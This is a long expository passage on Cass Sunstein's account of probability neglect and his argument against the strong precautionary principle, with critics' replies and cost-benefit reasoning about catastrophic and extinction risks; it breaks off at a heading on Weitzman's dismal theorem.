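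Fear of flying after the attacks of September 11 fits the theory better, since some people refused to fly while admitting that the risk was tiny. Sunstein grants that their choice could still be rational. Someone who can't get rid of a fear of flying has a good reason not to fly, because the flight and the days before it would be miserable.

The best fit on his list is the less famous case of shark attacks in 2001. A search of a news database found 940 references to shark attacks in the month before September 4. There was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased, and *Time* magazine's cover story put the chance of an attack at about a thirtieth of the chance of a lightning strike. New regulations followed anyway. The public seemed to largely ignore good data on the risk. But so much coverage could also have convinced people that attacks were common, which would be an example of the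 availability heuristic.

### A badly founded fear can still be correct

Sunstein writes that people who have strong negative feelings about arsenic or nuclear power are unlikely to think much about probability, "and hence they will overreact". This doesn't follow, because how someone came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A person who feared arsenic in tap water in 2001 only because the word suggests murder had a poor reason for the fear, but the EPA's estimate of the cancer risk per unit of arsenic has since risen more than twentyfold.

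To show that the public overreacts to a danger, Sunstein needs independent evidence that the danger is small, which the psychology of probability neglect can't provide. If he has that evidence, he doesn't need the psychology to prove that the fear is excessive, though it may help to explain why so many people are afraid.

America's *In Harm's Way*, a hostile 2005 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, attacks him on this point. The reviewer denies that pollution, nuclear power and genetically engineered seeds pose only tiny risks, and accuses Sunstein of leaving out the contrary evidence. This is the right kind of objection, but some of the review's claims are doubtful, and one of its main arguments fails. The reviewer says that if nuclear risks were tiny, the industry wouldn't need the law that limits its liability for accidents, and that if they are catastrophic, Sunstein contradicts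 himself by supporting both nuclear power and special precautions against catastrophe. But an accident can be both very unlikely and ruinous, and an industry could want protection from liability for exactly that reason.

Sunstein allows that people who can't assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case", which is maximin. He extends this to ordinary people who lack information because it is hard or costly to get. He adds that experts and governments can do better, at least when they have the probabilities. So a frightened public makes the mistake he describes only if somebody has a usable estimate of the risk and people have good reason to trust it. That was true of the shark attacks but probably not of the anthrax letters. At Love Canal, the residents and the health department disagreed about whether the dump had already made people ill.

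Even a mistaken fear can justify some regulation. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) treats public fear as a harm in itself and as a cause of other harms, such as the losses when people stop flying. He thinks the government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits outweigh the costs. In his 2002 essay, he prefers information and education, but if those fail, he accepts cheap safety measures. He also warns there that regulation can increase a fear by suggesting that there is something to be afraid of.

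This weakens the case for keeping public alarm out of regulation. Nobody had a good way to put a dollar value on fear, so Sunstein suggested using the intensity of public concern as a rough measure. He presumed that the government should not respond to groundless fear, but said that a strong political movement is good reason to think the fear needs attention. A public outcry can therefore show that people are distressed, even if his institutions would discount it as evidence of danger.

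### Dread, control and fairness

Slovic doubts that the public is making a mistake. In his view, experts judge a risk mainly by how many people it is likely to kill, while other people also consider whether it is dreadful, new, involuntary, beyond their control, unfairly shared, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. Sunstein quotes him as writing that "riskiness means more to people than 'expected number of fatalities'". Slovic calls the two outlooks rival rationalities and thinks each side should respect the other.

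Slovic's evidence came from asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as dread and control. The hazards that people feared most also got the worst ratings. Sunstein replies that the researchers suggested these qualities to the people doing the rating, who may give bad ratings to whatever they already think is deadly. The qualities also don't easily explain some of the rankings. Smoking ranked 9th out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, though people choose to use both. Pesticides ranked 7th and food irradiation 39th.

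Other findings by Slovic suggest that people often misjudge how many deaths a hazard causes. They overestimate deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimate deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. People may also notice a danger but overlook the drawbacks of removing it. Sunstein takes an example from Howard Margolis, another critic of Slovic. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts advised that the risk was small. They changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

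Sunstein calls his verdict on Slovic mixed. He agrees that the government should pay special attention to risks that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or fall mainly on children. Cost-benefit analysis can take some of this into account. For its arsenic rule, the EPA ran an alternative calculation that raised the value of the benefits by 7 percent because people could neither choose nor control their exposure.

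Slovic's account can justify a strong fear but not indifference to the odds. Suppose a woman thinks dying of cancer is twice as bad as dying suddenly. She has good reason to pay about twice as much to avoid the same risk of it. But if that risk rises tenfold, her payment should rise about tenfold too. Dread doesn't explain why people in the experiments responded so weakly to such differences.

### Fear as a cultural judgment

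Slovic later made a different criticism with the legal scholar Dan Kahan and other colleagues. In *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan et al., 2005), they argue that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews, a tendency they call cultural cognition. For example, someone who distrusts large companies may be quicker to believe that a factory is poisoning a river than someone who admires private enterprise. Cultural cognition helps to explain why people disagree about handguns or climate change. Sunstein's theory can't easily explain these disagreements because it describes errors that everybody is prone to make.

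This account also treats emotion differently. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who regards emotions as judgments of value. On her view, a person who feels fear when something she values is threatened is responding accurately, and a person who felt nothing would not fully grasp the situation. Kahan thinks that people who argue about a danger are often arguing about whose values the law will reflect. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers a chemical will cause, but their training doesn't qualify them to settle a dispute about values.

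In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggested that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that talk of costs and benefits helps people avoid open conflict over values.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly another source of error. Officials should respect people's values, he wrote, but it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as failures of reasoning.

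Kahan and his colleagues then spent a decade testing whether cultural cognition comes from quick, intuitive thinking, as Sunstein supposed. Kahan presents his side in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*. In several studies, the people most inclined to effortful reasoning were also the most divided about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. In experiments, they used their skill to find evidence for their own group's position and explain away the rest. Kahan considers this rational for each person, because one citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can make her lose the support of her friends.

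These results count against Sunstein's diagnosis, but they don't show that the fears are correct. Two groups that disagree about whether concealed handguns make people safer can't both be right, however carefully they reason. Kahan accepts that when everyone reasons this way, the public and its representatives may fail to agree on the best evidence about real dangers, which leaves a role for experts.

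It also makes the experts harder to trust, since they tend to reason carefully. Kahan and colleagues think worldviews help explain why experts disagree with one another. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities, though the gap between toxicologists and the public was much larger. Insulating experts from voters would not remove the influence of their worldviews or employers.

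### Asking what could happen

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends attention to the worst case more directly in *Worst Cases* (2006). He contrasts probabilistic thinking, which means considering how likely an event is, with possibilistic thinking, which means considering what could happen and preparing for it. In his view, people who disregard the odds and focus on the consequences may be reasoning well.

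Clarke's approach makes most sense when preparation is cheap and the odds are hard to estimate. A town beside a large chlorine tank should probably have an evacuation plan whether the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 50,000, and its officials may never learn which figure is closer. The approach is less helpful when preparation is expensive. The list of possible disasters is endless, and a town that can afford to prepare for only one of two equally terrible disasters needs to know which is more likely.

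Sunstein's essay, published before Clarke's book, contains part of a reply to it. Sunstein accepts worst-case analysis where nobody can assign probabilities, and he says it might be worthwhile to spend heavily to guard against an unlikely, large-scale catastrophe, such as an attack on a nuclear power plant. He would want officials to use probabilities where they are available.

Until 1986, US federal regulations required agencies to describe the worst case in their environmental impact statements and indicate how probable it was. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement and told agencies to consider unlikely harms only if they had real evidence for them. The Forest Service then declined to study the worst that a development plan could do to a herd of mule deer in Washington State, and the Supreme Court upheld the new approach. Sunstein thinks environmental groups and the government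 both acted rationally, because the groups knew that a frightening scenario would attract attention and the government expected people to overreact to it.

### When people ignore unlikely disasters

Sunstein points out that the change suggested officials could open a wildlife estuary to supertankers without studying the possibility of a catastrophic oil spill. A rule that protects the public from overreaction can therefore allow officials to ignore an unlikely disaster. He also says that describing the worst case may be a good way to overcome "public torpor" about a problem that deserves attention.

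Ordinary people ignore unlikely disasters too. Sunstein's New Republic article *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, discusses people who had disregarded official warnings. He blames unrealistic optimism, a wish to avoid unpleasant thoughts, and the availability heuristic, since people who remember false alarms expect another one. He would use probability neglect to make people safer, by reminding them of disasters that did happen and directing their attention to the worst case so that they stop thinking about the odds.

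In his 2002 essay, Sunstein considers whether officials who frighten people about a risk are manipulating them. He thinks the practice is acceptable if the risk is serious and voters can hold the government to account, and he notes that companies use similar techniques to encourage people to take risks. But officials have to know that the risk is serious before they frighten anyone, so they need an estimate of its probability even though the public will ignore it.

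They may also find the fear hard to undo. Sunstein knows of no method that reliably calms people about a remote danger, and reports that even reassuring discussion tends to increase their concern. His best suggestion is to change the subject and let time pass. If the disaster never comes, people will remember another false alarm when they hear the next warning.

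## The argument that strong precaution forbids every option

Sunstein's logical claim is that a regulator who applied the strong precautionary principle to every option would find that it forbade all of them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that may cause serious harm, unless somebody shows that the step is safe.
2. The harms that follow from a precaution, or from doing nothing, count as harms.
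3. In real disputes every option, including inaction, may cause serious harm.
4. So the principle forbids every option.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle must reject or amend at least one of them. Sunstein calls the principle "paralyzing", which is slightly misleading, because a regulator who does nothing also violates it. In 2008 he wrote more precisely that it "condemns the very steps that it requires".

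The legal scholar Stone (2001) had already come close to this result in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?* The United Nations General Assembly declared in the World Charter for Nature (1982) that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands such effects, so Stone took the literal instruction to be "Don't do anything." Sunstein goes one step further and argues that strong precaution forbids doing nothing as well, since nobody fully understands the effects of that either.

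The argument applies to inaction as well as regulation, so it is not a case for deregulation. Sunstein thinks the facts justify controls on greenhouse gases. He also rejects Aaron Wildavsky's proposal to replace precaution with "resilience", the idea that nature and society can absorb most shocks, because only some systems are resilient.

### Slow drug approval

Suppose a company has tested a new heart drug in small trials, and a regulator must decide whether to require several more years of testing. If the regulator approves the drug now, some patients may die from a side effect that the small trials missed. If the regulator waits, some patients may die of heart disease that the drug would have treated. Approving it only for the sickest patients exposes them to any such side effect and leaves everyone else untreated. Nobody can show that any of these options is free of serious harm, so the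 strong precautionary principle forbids all of them. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, asks whether the precautionary choice is to require extensive testing or to do the opposite.

In this case the precaution does harm by holding back something useful. A precaution can also push people towards a different danger. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, and Sunstein thinks it highly likely that this increased their risk. His two articles contain many examples of both kinds, including these:

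| Subject of dispute | Possible harm without restrictions | Possible harm with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines | Dangerous side effects | Deaths that the medicines would have prevented |
| Genetically modified crops | Ecological damage and risks to health | Loss of cheaper, healthier food in poor countries |
| Nuclear power | Accidents, possibly catastrophic | More coal burning, with air pollution and global warming |
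| Asbestos products | Cancer | Cancer from the substitutes |
| Ozone at ground level | Illness and death from breathing it | More skin cancer and cataracts |
| Naval exercises | Harm to marine mammals | A less prepared navy |

Examples can't show that every option is dangerous in every dispute. If a manufacturer could replace a toxic dye with a harmless one for slightly more money, banning the toxic dye would seem to carry no serious risk. Sunstein partly answers this objection by arguing that expensive regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy, so the expense itself may cause deaths. Researchers have estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million, $15 million or $50 million that it costs. At those rates, the 2001 arsenic rule, which cost about $181 million a year, would cause about 25, 12 or 4 deaths a year, while the EPA expected it to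 prevent 21 to 30.

Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, and he cites two economists who think such deaths are possible but unlikely. He says only that reasonable people believe in the effect, which is enough for his argument because the principle he is attacking requires action on speculative evidence. But his argument does not apply to a precaution that costs almost nothing, like the ban on the dye. He accepts such measures, which some writers call "prudent avoidance".

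### Why the principle seems to give guidance

People who invoke the precautionary principle are usually confident that it counts against a particular option, such as genetically modified crops or nuclear power. Sunstein thinks they can apply it only because they see some of the risks and overlook the rest, and he explains which ones they overlook by five psychological tendencies.

Loss aversion can make people overlook the harm that precaution causes. In experiments, people given a coffee mug valued it far more than people who weren't given one. Similarly, people see a drug's side effects as a loss compared with how things are now, but a cure that never arrives as only a missed gain. Someone thinking this way about a new heart drug will worry about the patients it might poison and hardly notice those who die waiting for it. Sunstein adds that people tolerate familiar dangers, such as driving,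 better than new ones of the same size.

The belief that nature is benign has a similar effect, because it makes human interventions look like the main source of danger. In one survey, 85 percent of toxicologists disagreed with the view, held by most people, that natural chemicals are safer than manufactured ones. Sunstein cites an estimate that ionizing radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human sources.

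The availability heuristic makes some dangers easier to notice than others. Americans remembered the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Sunstein thinks the French had no strong movement to ban nuclear power partly because they had relied heavily on it without a comparable accident. Strict rules for reactors might lead to more coal burning, but people need several steps of reasoning to see this, and no single event brings it to mind.

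Probability neglect then keeps people's attention on the most frightening outcome, however unlikely it is. The experiments gave this only moderate support, so it is one of the less secure parts of the explanation.

Sunstein gives most weight to what he calls system neglect, the failure to trace the effects of a change through a whole system. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region. They could drill wells, vaccinate children or improve the care of cattle, and a computer projected the results over decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, produced disasters. They increased the number of cattle, for example, without foreseeing overgrazing. The successful participants took small, reversible steps or considered all the effects at once.

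A poll from the late 1990s suggests that support for environmental measures depends heavily on which effects people consider. About 63 percent of Americans agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost", and 59 percent supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming. But 52 percent said they would oppose the treaty if it cost an average household $50 a month, and only 11 percent would support it at $100 or more.

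This account fits how governments behave. Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers found that Europe had been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. Sunstein thinks every society has to be selective, because none can take strict precautions against every risk.

However, the psychology explains a mistake only if people are trying to apply the universal principle that Sunstein describes. Someone may believe that companies have a special duty to prove their products safe, and that nobody has a similar duty to prevent heart disease. She can support long drug trials while knowing that patients will die during them. Her principle is narrower than the one Sunstein attacks, and she can apply it without overlooking anything.

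Psychology can also support the principle. Officials may ignore harms that are far in the future, and people often treat small risks as zero, so a rule that leans towards protection might correct those errors. Sunstein finds this plausible in some settings, but he replies that health and the environment are often at risk whether or not officials regulate, and that officials may just as easily overlook the people who would benefit from a new crop.

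### Whether the principle must be so strong

Few advocates would forbid every step that might cause serious harm. Sachs (2011) is one of the few legal scholars to defend the strong principle. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, he rejects versions that require zero risk and calls them outliers. Under his version, the government should presume in favour of regulating an activity that poses a serious threat, unless the activity's proponent shows that the risk is acceptable.

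Some people do hold the more extreme view that Sunstein criticizes, though it may be an easy one to refute. Brent Blackwelder, for example, demanded proof that no damage will occur. Participants at a 1994 European conference on the seas declared that even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that versions of the principle share a structure. Each specifies a kind of damage, a standard of evidence that an activity may cause it, and a remedy. Much of the paralysis argument depends on the standard of evidence. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid any remedy, because anyone can imagine a chain of events leading from the remedy to a disaster. A climate treaty, for example, might cause a depression, which might cause a war. A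 stricter standard excludes stories like this one. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe.

Sunstein's version already includes a threshold of scientific plausibility, but a very low one. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010), he defends this reading by pointing to definitions that require action as soon as there is evidence that harm "may" occur. Without a minimum probability, he says, such evidence exists in almost every case.

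A higher threshold saves the principle from this objection only when it excludes the harms on one side of a dispute. It would probably exclude the deaths that regulatory spending may cause. It helps much less with nuclear power, because there is good evidence both that reactors can have accidents and that burning coal harms health. It also helps little with the heart drug, since medicines have often had unexpected side effects and untreated heart disease kills people.

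Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argued in 2015 that a regulator should apply the same version of the principle to a precaution as to the activity it restricts, and should adopt only precautions that pass. This rule prevents the double standard that Sunstein complains of, in which a speculative risk from a crop justifies a ban but a speculative risk from the ban is ignored. It also gives guidance whenever at least one option passes. If none does, the regulator needs a different version of the principle or some way to compare the options.

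The environmental charter in France's constitution instead requires "provisional and proportionate" measures when serious and irreversible damage is possible but uncertain. Sunstein asks how a measure can be proportionate to a risk when nobody knows how large the risk is. If "proportionate" allows officials to weigh costs, benefits and substitute risks, he has no objection, but he then classes the charter as a weak version of the principle. If it means they must remove every possible danger whatever the cost, the original problem returns, because they might have to block a risky medicine that would save lives.

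### Whether the harms of precaution count

A defender could also say that the principle does not cover the harms of delay. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, puts harm that people cause to health and the environment at the principle's core. People do not cause most heart disease in the way a company causes a drug's side effects. On this reading, the principle does not cover deaths from heart disease during the trials, so it clearly requires the regulator to keep testing.

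This solves the logical problem but creates a moral one. The defender must explain why a death the drug causes should count when a death it would have prevented does not. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, which could justify giving extra weight to the side effect. Ignoring the heart patients altogether is much harder to justify.

A principle limited to harms that people cause would also leave out some dangers that environmental regulators deal with, such as natural arsenic in drinking water.

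The restriction does not help when people cause the harms on both sides, as they do with nuclear power and coal. Stone gives the example of using microbes to clean up oil spills or nuclear waste. The microbes might escape and do damage, but leaving the oil or waste alone is dangerous too. A rule that favours the environment does not help a regulator choose between these options, because both threaten the environment.

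A defender could narrow the principle again, to technologies whose effects are uncertain. It would then hold back a new kind of reactor but not an old coal plant, whose effects scientists understand well. The regulator would have guidance, but might keep the more dangerous plant running because its dangers are familiar.

### Who has to prove what

Sachs, who calls the paralysis argument "a hyperbolic mischaracterization", has a better reply to it. He treats the principle mainly as a rule about the burden of proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as one of several procedural interpretations. Someone who wants to sell a product that poses a serious threat must show that it meets a safety standard. Until then, the government restricts it, perhaps with a ban, a limit on use or a warning label. The burden falls on the seller, so the rule does not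 require regulators to prove that their own restrictions are safe.

Sachs's main example is the American law on toxic chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. In the act's first 35 years, the agency restricted only five chemicals. In 1991 a federal court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not compared the costs and benefits of milder measures. The court also noted that many of the likely substitutes were carcinogenic. Sunstein cites the ban as an example of a risk-risk tradeoff.

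Sachs argues that this burden of proof also discouraged research. A manufacturer had good reason not to test its chemical, because the results might give regulators the evidence they needed to restrict it. By 2011 basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had gone on sale in the United States. The European Union's chemicals law gives companies the opposite incentive by requiring them to submit basic toxicity data before they can sell a chemical that they make or import in quantities of ten tons or more.

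Sachs also cites the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines as a successful example of strong precaution, although Sunstein uses premarket drug testing to argue that the principle is paralysing. The agency does reach decisions, so putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer need not block every drug. But it can do so because companies do not have to prove that their drugs are harmless. If they did, they could never sell chemotherapy, which is toxic but allowed because untreated cancer is usually worse. The example therefore supports Sachs's version of the principle better than Blackwelder's.

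The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Sachs wants regulators to avoid treating dangerous products as safe, and he accepts that they will sometimes restrict a product that turns out to be less dangerous than they feared. He points out that the law has to put the burden on someone, and that American chemical law also made a choice when it presumed chemicals were safe. This is a good answer to anyone who regards the existing rules as neutral, but waiting can still cause harm. For example, patients may die while a company gathers the evidence for its drug.

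Sachs recommends the principle only for some risks. He thinks it suits toxic chemicals because the harm may be widespread and appear decades later, when victims will struggle to sue. Lawsuits or private agreements may work better for risks that affect only a few people. Legislators therefore need a basis other than the principle itself for deciding where to apply it, and they have good reason to consider the likely harms on each side.

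The same difficulty arises within a field. If the owners of a nuclear plant and a coal plant both had to show that their risks were acceptable, a regulator could hardly judge either plant without asking what would replace it. Sachs would allow that question, since he says a company could meet its burden of proof by showing that an activity's benefits outweigh its costs. The company would then have to do the analysis that the government usually does.

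### When one risk is much larger

The risks on each side of a dispute are seldom equal. Suppose the heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 2 percent chance of having a defect that would kill 5,000 patients before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would reveal the defect.

- Waiting a year costs 1,000 lives.
- Approving the drug now has an expected cost of 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 lives.

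Both options may cause serious harm, so the strong principle forbids both, even though waiting is ten times worse on these figures. If the chance of a defect were 40 percent, the expected deaths from approving the drug now would be 2,000, and the regulator should wait.

This is consistent with the premise about real disputes, because each option still carries a serious risk. But it shows that the regulator needs to compare the risks, and the strong principle gives her no way to do that. Sunstein expects defenders of the principle to argue that the dangers of climate change are far greater than those of reducing emissions. He calls this comparison sensible but says it substantially changes the principle.

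A fair comparison would include the unintended benefits of a precaution too. Citing work by Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, Sunstein acknowledges that a regulation may reduce risks other than the one it targets. Cutting coal use to slow global warming, for example, also cleans the air. A regulator who looked for harmful side effects but not helpful ones would be biased against precaution.

In other cases the comparison goes against precaution. European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in foods such as peanut butter, were expected to prevent one death a year in a region where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the European Union by 64 percent. Sunstein uses this case to answer people who defend precaution as a way of protecting the poor.

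### The version that the argument defeats

Sunstein concedes that an amended principle can escape his argument, but adds that the amendments make it less distinctive because it starts to resemble an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. That is a fair description of a principle that requires proportionate measures or compares the risks on each side, but it is less fair to Sachs's version. Even with the same standard and the same evidence, an untested chemical stays on sale if the EPA has to show that its dangers outweigh its benefits, but stays off the market if the manufacturer has to show the reverse.

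The argument succeeds against a rule that forbids any action for which there is even weak evidence of serious harm, counts the harms caused by precautions themselves, and gives no way to compare one harm with another. It does not apply to the weak principle in the Rio Declaration, and it does not defeat a licensing rule for toxic chemicals.

Many people who demand proof of safety probably fall between these positions. They have new products and activities in mind and have not considered whether the demand also applies to regulation. Sunstein's argument forces them to decide whether to count the harms that precautions cause. If they do, their rule will often forbid every option. If they don't, the rule is clear, but they have to defend it to the patients waiting for the drug.

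## Cost-benefit analysis when the worst case is a catastrophe

A regulator who accepts that every option carries some danger still has to choose one. Most critics of strong precaution would have her compare them using cost-benefit analysis. This method can justify heavy spending on remote dangers, though opponents often describe it as an excuse for inaction. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used it in *Catastrophe* (2004) to argue for aggressive controls on greenhouse gases and for more attention to disasters that will almost certainly never happen. Sunstein drew on Posner's book for his qualified defence of the method.

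### The price of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Economists call the amount that people would pay for each death prevented the value of a statistical life. The EPA's old figure of $6.1 million is out of date. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, which means that a typical American would pay $13.70 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the danger is human extinction, about 8 billion people face that chance together:

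8 billion × $13.7 million × 1/1,000,000 ≈ $110 billion

A $20 billion precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth $110 billion, more than five times its cost. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $11 billion and would fail the cost-benefit test. A precaution that removed the whole risk would also fail if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, because it would then be worth only $110 million. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore support a costly precaution against a very unlikely disaster without neglecting probability.

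The $110 billion figure depends on several choices. It applies an American value to everyone, though most people in the world could not afford $13.70 as easily as an American could. If the regulator counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States, the total would fall to about $4.7 billion. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which makes eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of it worth $600 million. On either of these figures, the $20 billion precaution would cost more than the benefit it provides.

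The value of a statistical life also comes from small risks, and it stops making sense for large ones. Multiplying it by 8 billion people puts the price of certain extinction at $110 quadrillion, which nobody could pay because it is roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year.

### Break-even analysis

A regulator can sometimes reach a decision without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts cannot say where in that range the true figure lies, but even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the rule should go ahead. The same reasoning can count against precaution. If a new technology causes $500 million in harm and brings benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

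The decision is harder when the range includes values below the cost. Suppose the cybersecurity rule's benefits could be as low as $20 million. If the only possible benefits are $20 million and $5 billion, and *p* is the chance of the larger one, the rule breaks even when

p × $5 billion + (1 − p) × $20 million = $100 million

which gives a *p* of about 1.6 percent. The regulator doesn't need an exact probability. She needs to judge only whether the chance of the large benefit is above or below 1.6 percent. For the $20 billion precaution against extinction, the break-even point is a reduction in risk of about 1 in 5.5 million.

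Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis sometimes fails, such as when the costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion and nobody can say which values are more likely.

### Whether anyone can estimate such small chances

Few people could say with confidence whether a risk of extinction is above or below 1 in 5.5 million. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think it is misleading to give any probability for catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation, and that we can talk about such events "only in terms of stories".

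Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, defends the use of numbers with Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned a probability to every event, whether or not they admit it. Someone who says nobody can know the odds of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still takes the subway to work, which she would not do if she thought an attack was likely.

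Phillips-Robins also discusses the Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that ignoring the laws of probability is irrational. Suppose a man pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. One could object that the man can refuse to bet, but Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator can't refuse to decide, since leaving a danger alone is also a decision.

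This shows that regulators can't avoid judging probabilities, but not that their estimates deserve much trust. The commuter's choice shows only that she thinks the chance of an attack is below some level. She may have no idea whether it is one in a million or one in a billion, and the difference hardly matters to her decision. But a regulator valuing a risk of extinction would get $110 billion using the first probability and $110 million using the second.

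Experts who estimate that a risk is tiny may have made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that this possibility can matter more than the estimate. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and the chance of destruction in that case is 1 in 1,000, the possible mistake alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the risk they calculated. But the second 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and someone who wanted to stop the experiment could easily choose a larger one.

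Phillips-Robins accepts part of this problem. When a result depends on a very small probability of an enormous loss, he wants agencies to give reasons in words as well as numbers. He also worries about the opposite error, in which analysts leave catastrophes out and the analysis is too lax about them. Some of the climate models the US government used to estimate the damage from carbon dioxide left out extreme warming, and in 2022 he knew of no public cost-benefit assessment that put a value on reducing the risk of pandemics. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

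### The objection to pricing lives

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling object to putting a price on life. In their book *Priceless*, they call cost-benefit analysis morally obtuse and deny that human deaths are mere costs.

They also criticize the evidence behind the price, which comes mostly from studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Workers often know little about the dangers or have no better job to choose. Some studies find that non-union workers get little or no extra pay for danger, and that African Americans get much less than white workers, but no regulator should conclude that these workers' lives are worth less. Wage studies also ignore what people would pay to protect others, such as their children.

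This last omission is especially important for extinction, which would kill everyone a person cares about. Someone who would pay $13.70 to protect herself might pay much more to protect her family as well, so $110 billion may be too low.

Analysts could ask people directly what they would pay, but probability neglect distorts the answers. The average answers of the Chicago students who read the plain description of cancer imply that preventing one case is worth $19 million when the risk is 1 in 100,000, but $71 million when it is 1 in 1,000,000. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that issues the government's instructions for cost-benefit analysis, warns in *Circular A-4* (2023) that people often misjudge small changes in the probability of rare, costly events.

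Sunstein agrees that willingness to pay is sometimes the wrong basis for policy. Poor people can't pay much for safety, and people may want stricter protection as citizens than they would buy as consumers. But regulations cost some amount for each life they save, even if the government refuses to state a price. Studies have found that this cost is $100,000 or less for some American regulations and tens of millions for others. Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that these studies undervalue regulation because they leave out illness and damage to ecosystems and discount lives saved in the future.

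Ackerman and Heinzerling's objections are a good reason not to treat $110 billion as the full value of removing the risk. They are less useful to a regulator deciding whether to spend $20 billion to remove it. The precautionary principle, which Ackerman and Heinzerling prefer, does not tell her how much to spend.

### Discounting and future generations

Economists discount future gains and losses, counting them for less the later they occur. At a discount rate *r*, they divide the value of a gain or loss *t* years away by (1 + r)^t. At 7 percent, a rate American agencies have long used, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers in twenty years counts the same as preventing about 260 today. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that lives, unlike money, cannot be invested to earn interest.

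Over a century, the choice of discount rate can decide the result of the analysis. The table shows the present value of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction 100 years from now, if removing the same chance of extinction now is worth $110 billion.

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2% | $15 billion |
| 3% | $5.7 billion |
| 7% | $127 million |

People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is a sensible reason to discount future money, but it doesn't explain why their deaths should matter less.

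Uncertainty about the right discount rate also raises the present value of future benefits. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. A dollar received in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at the lower rate and about a tenth of a cent at the higher one. The average is about 18.5 cents, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7 percent, far below the two rates' average of 4 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that this effect grows with time. In 2023 OMB therefore told agencies to use 2 percent for the next few decades and lower rates after that.

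Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and the $110 billion figure excludes them. Phillips-Robins mentions researchers who think losing humanity's entire future would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people but let the rest recover. He leaves that argument open because policies that guard against catastrophe usually guard against extinction too.

OMB's 2023 circular mentions the chance of a sufficiently catastrophic event as a possible reason to discount the distant future, presumably because there may be nobody left to benefit. This makes sense for a project like a bridge, which doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. But an analyst who applied the same discount to the benefits of preventing the catastrophe would be treating the risk of disaster as a reason not to prevent it.

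### Weitzman's dismal theorem

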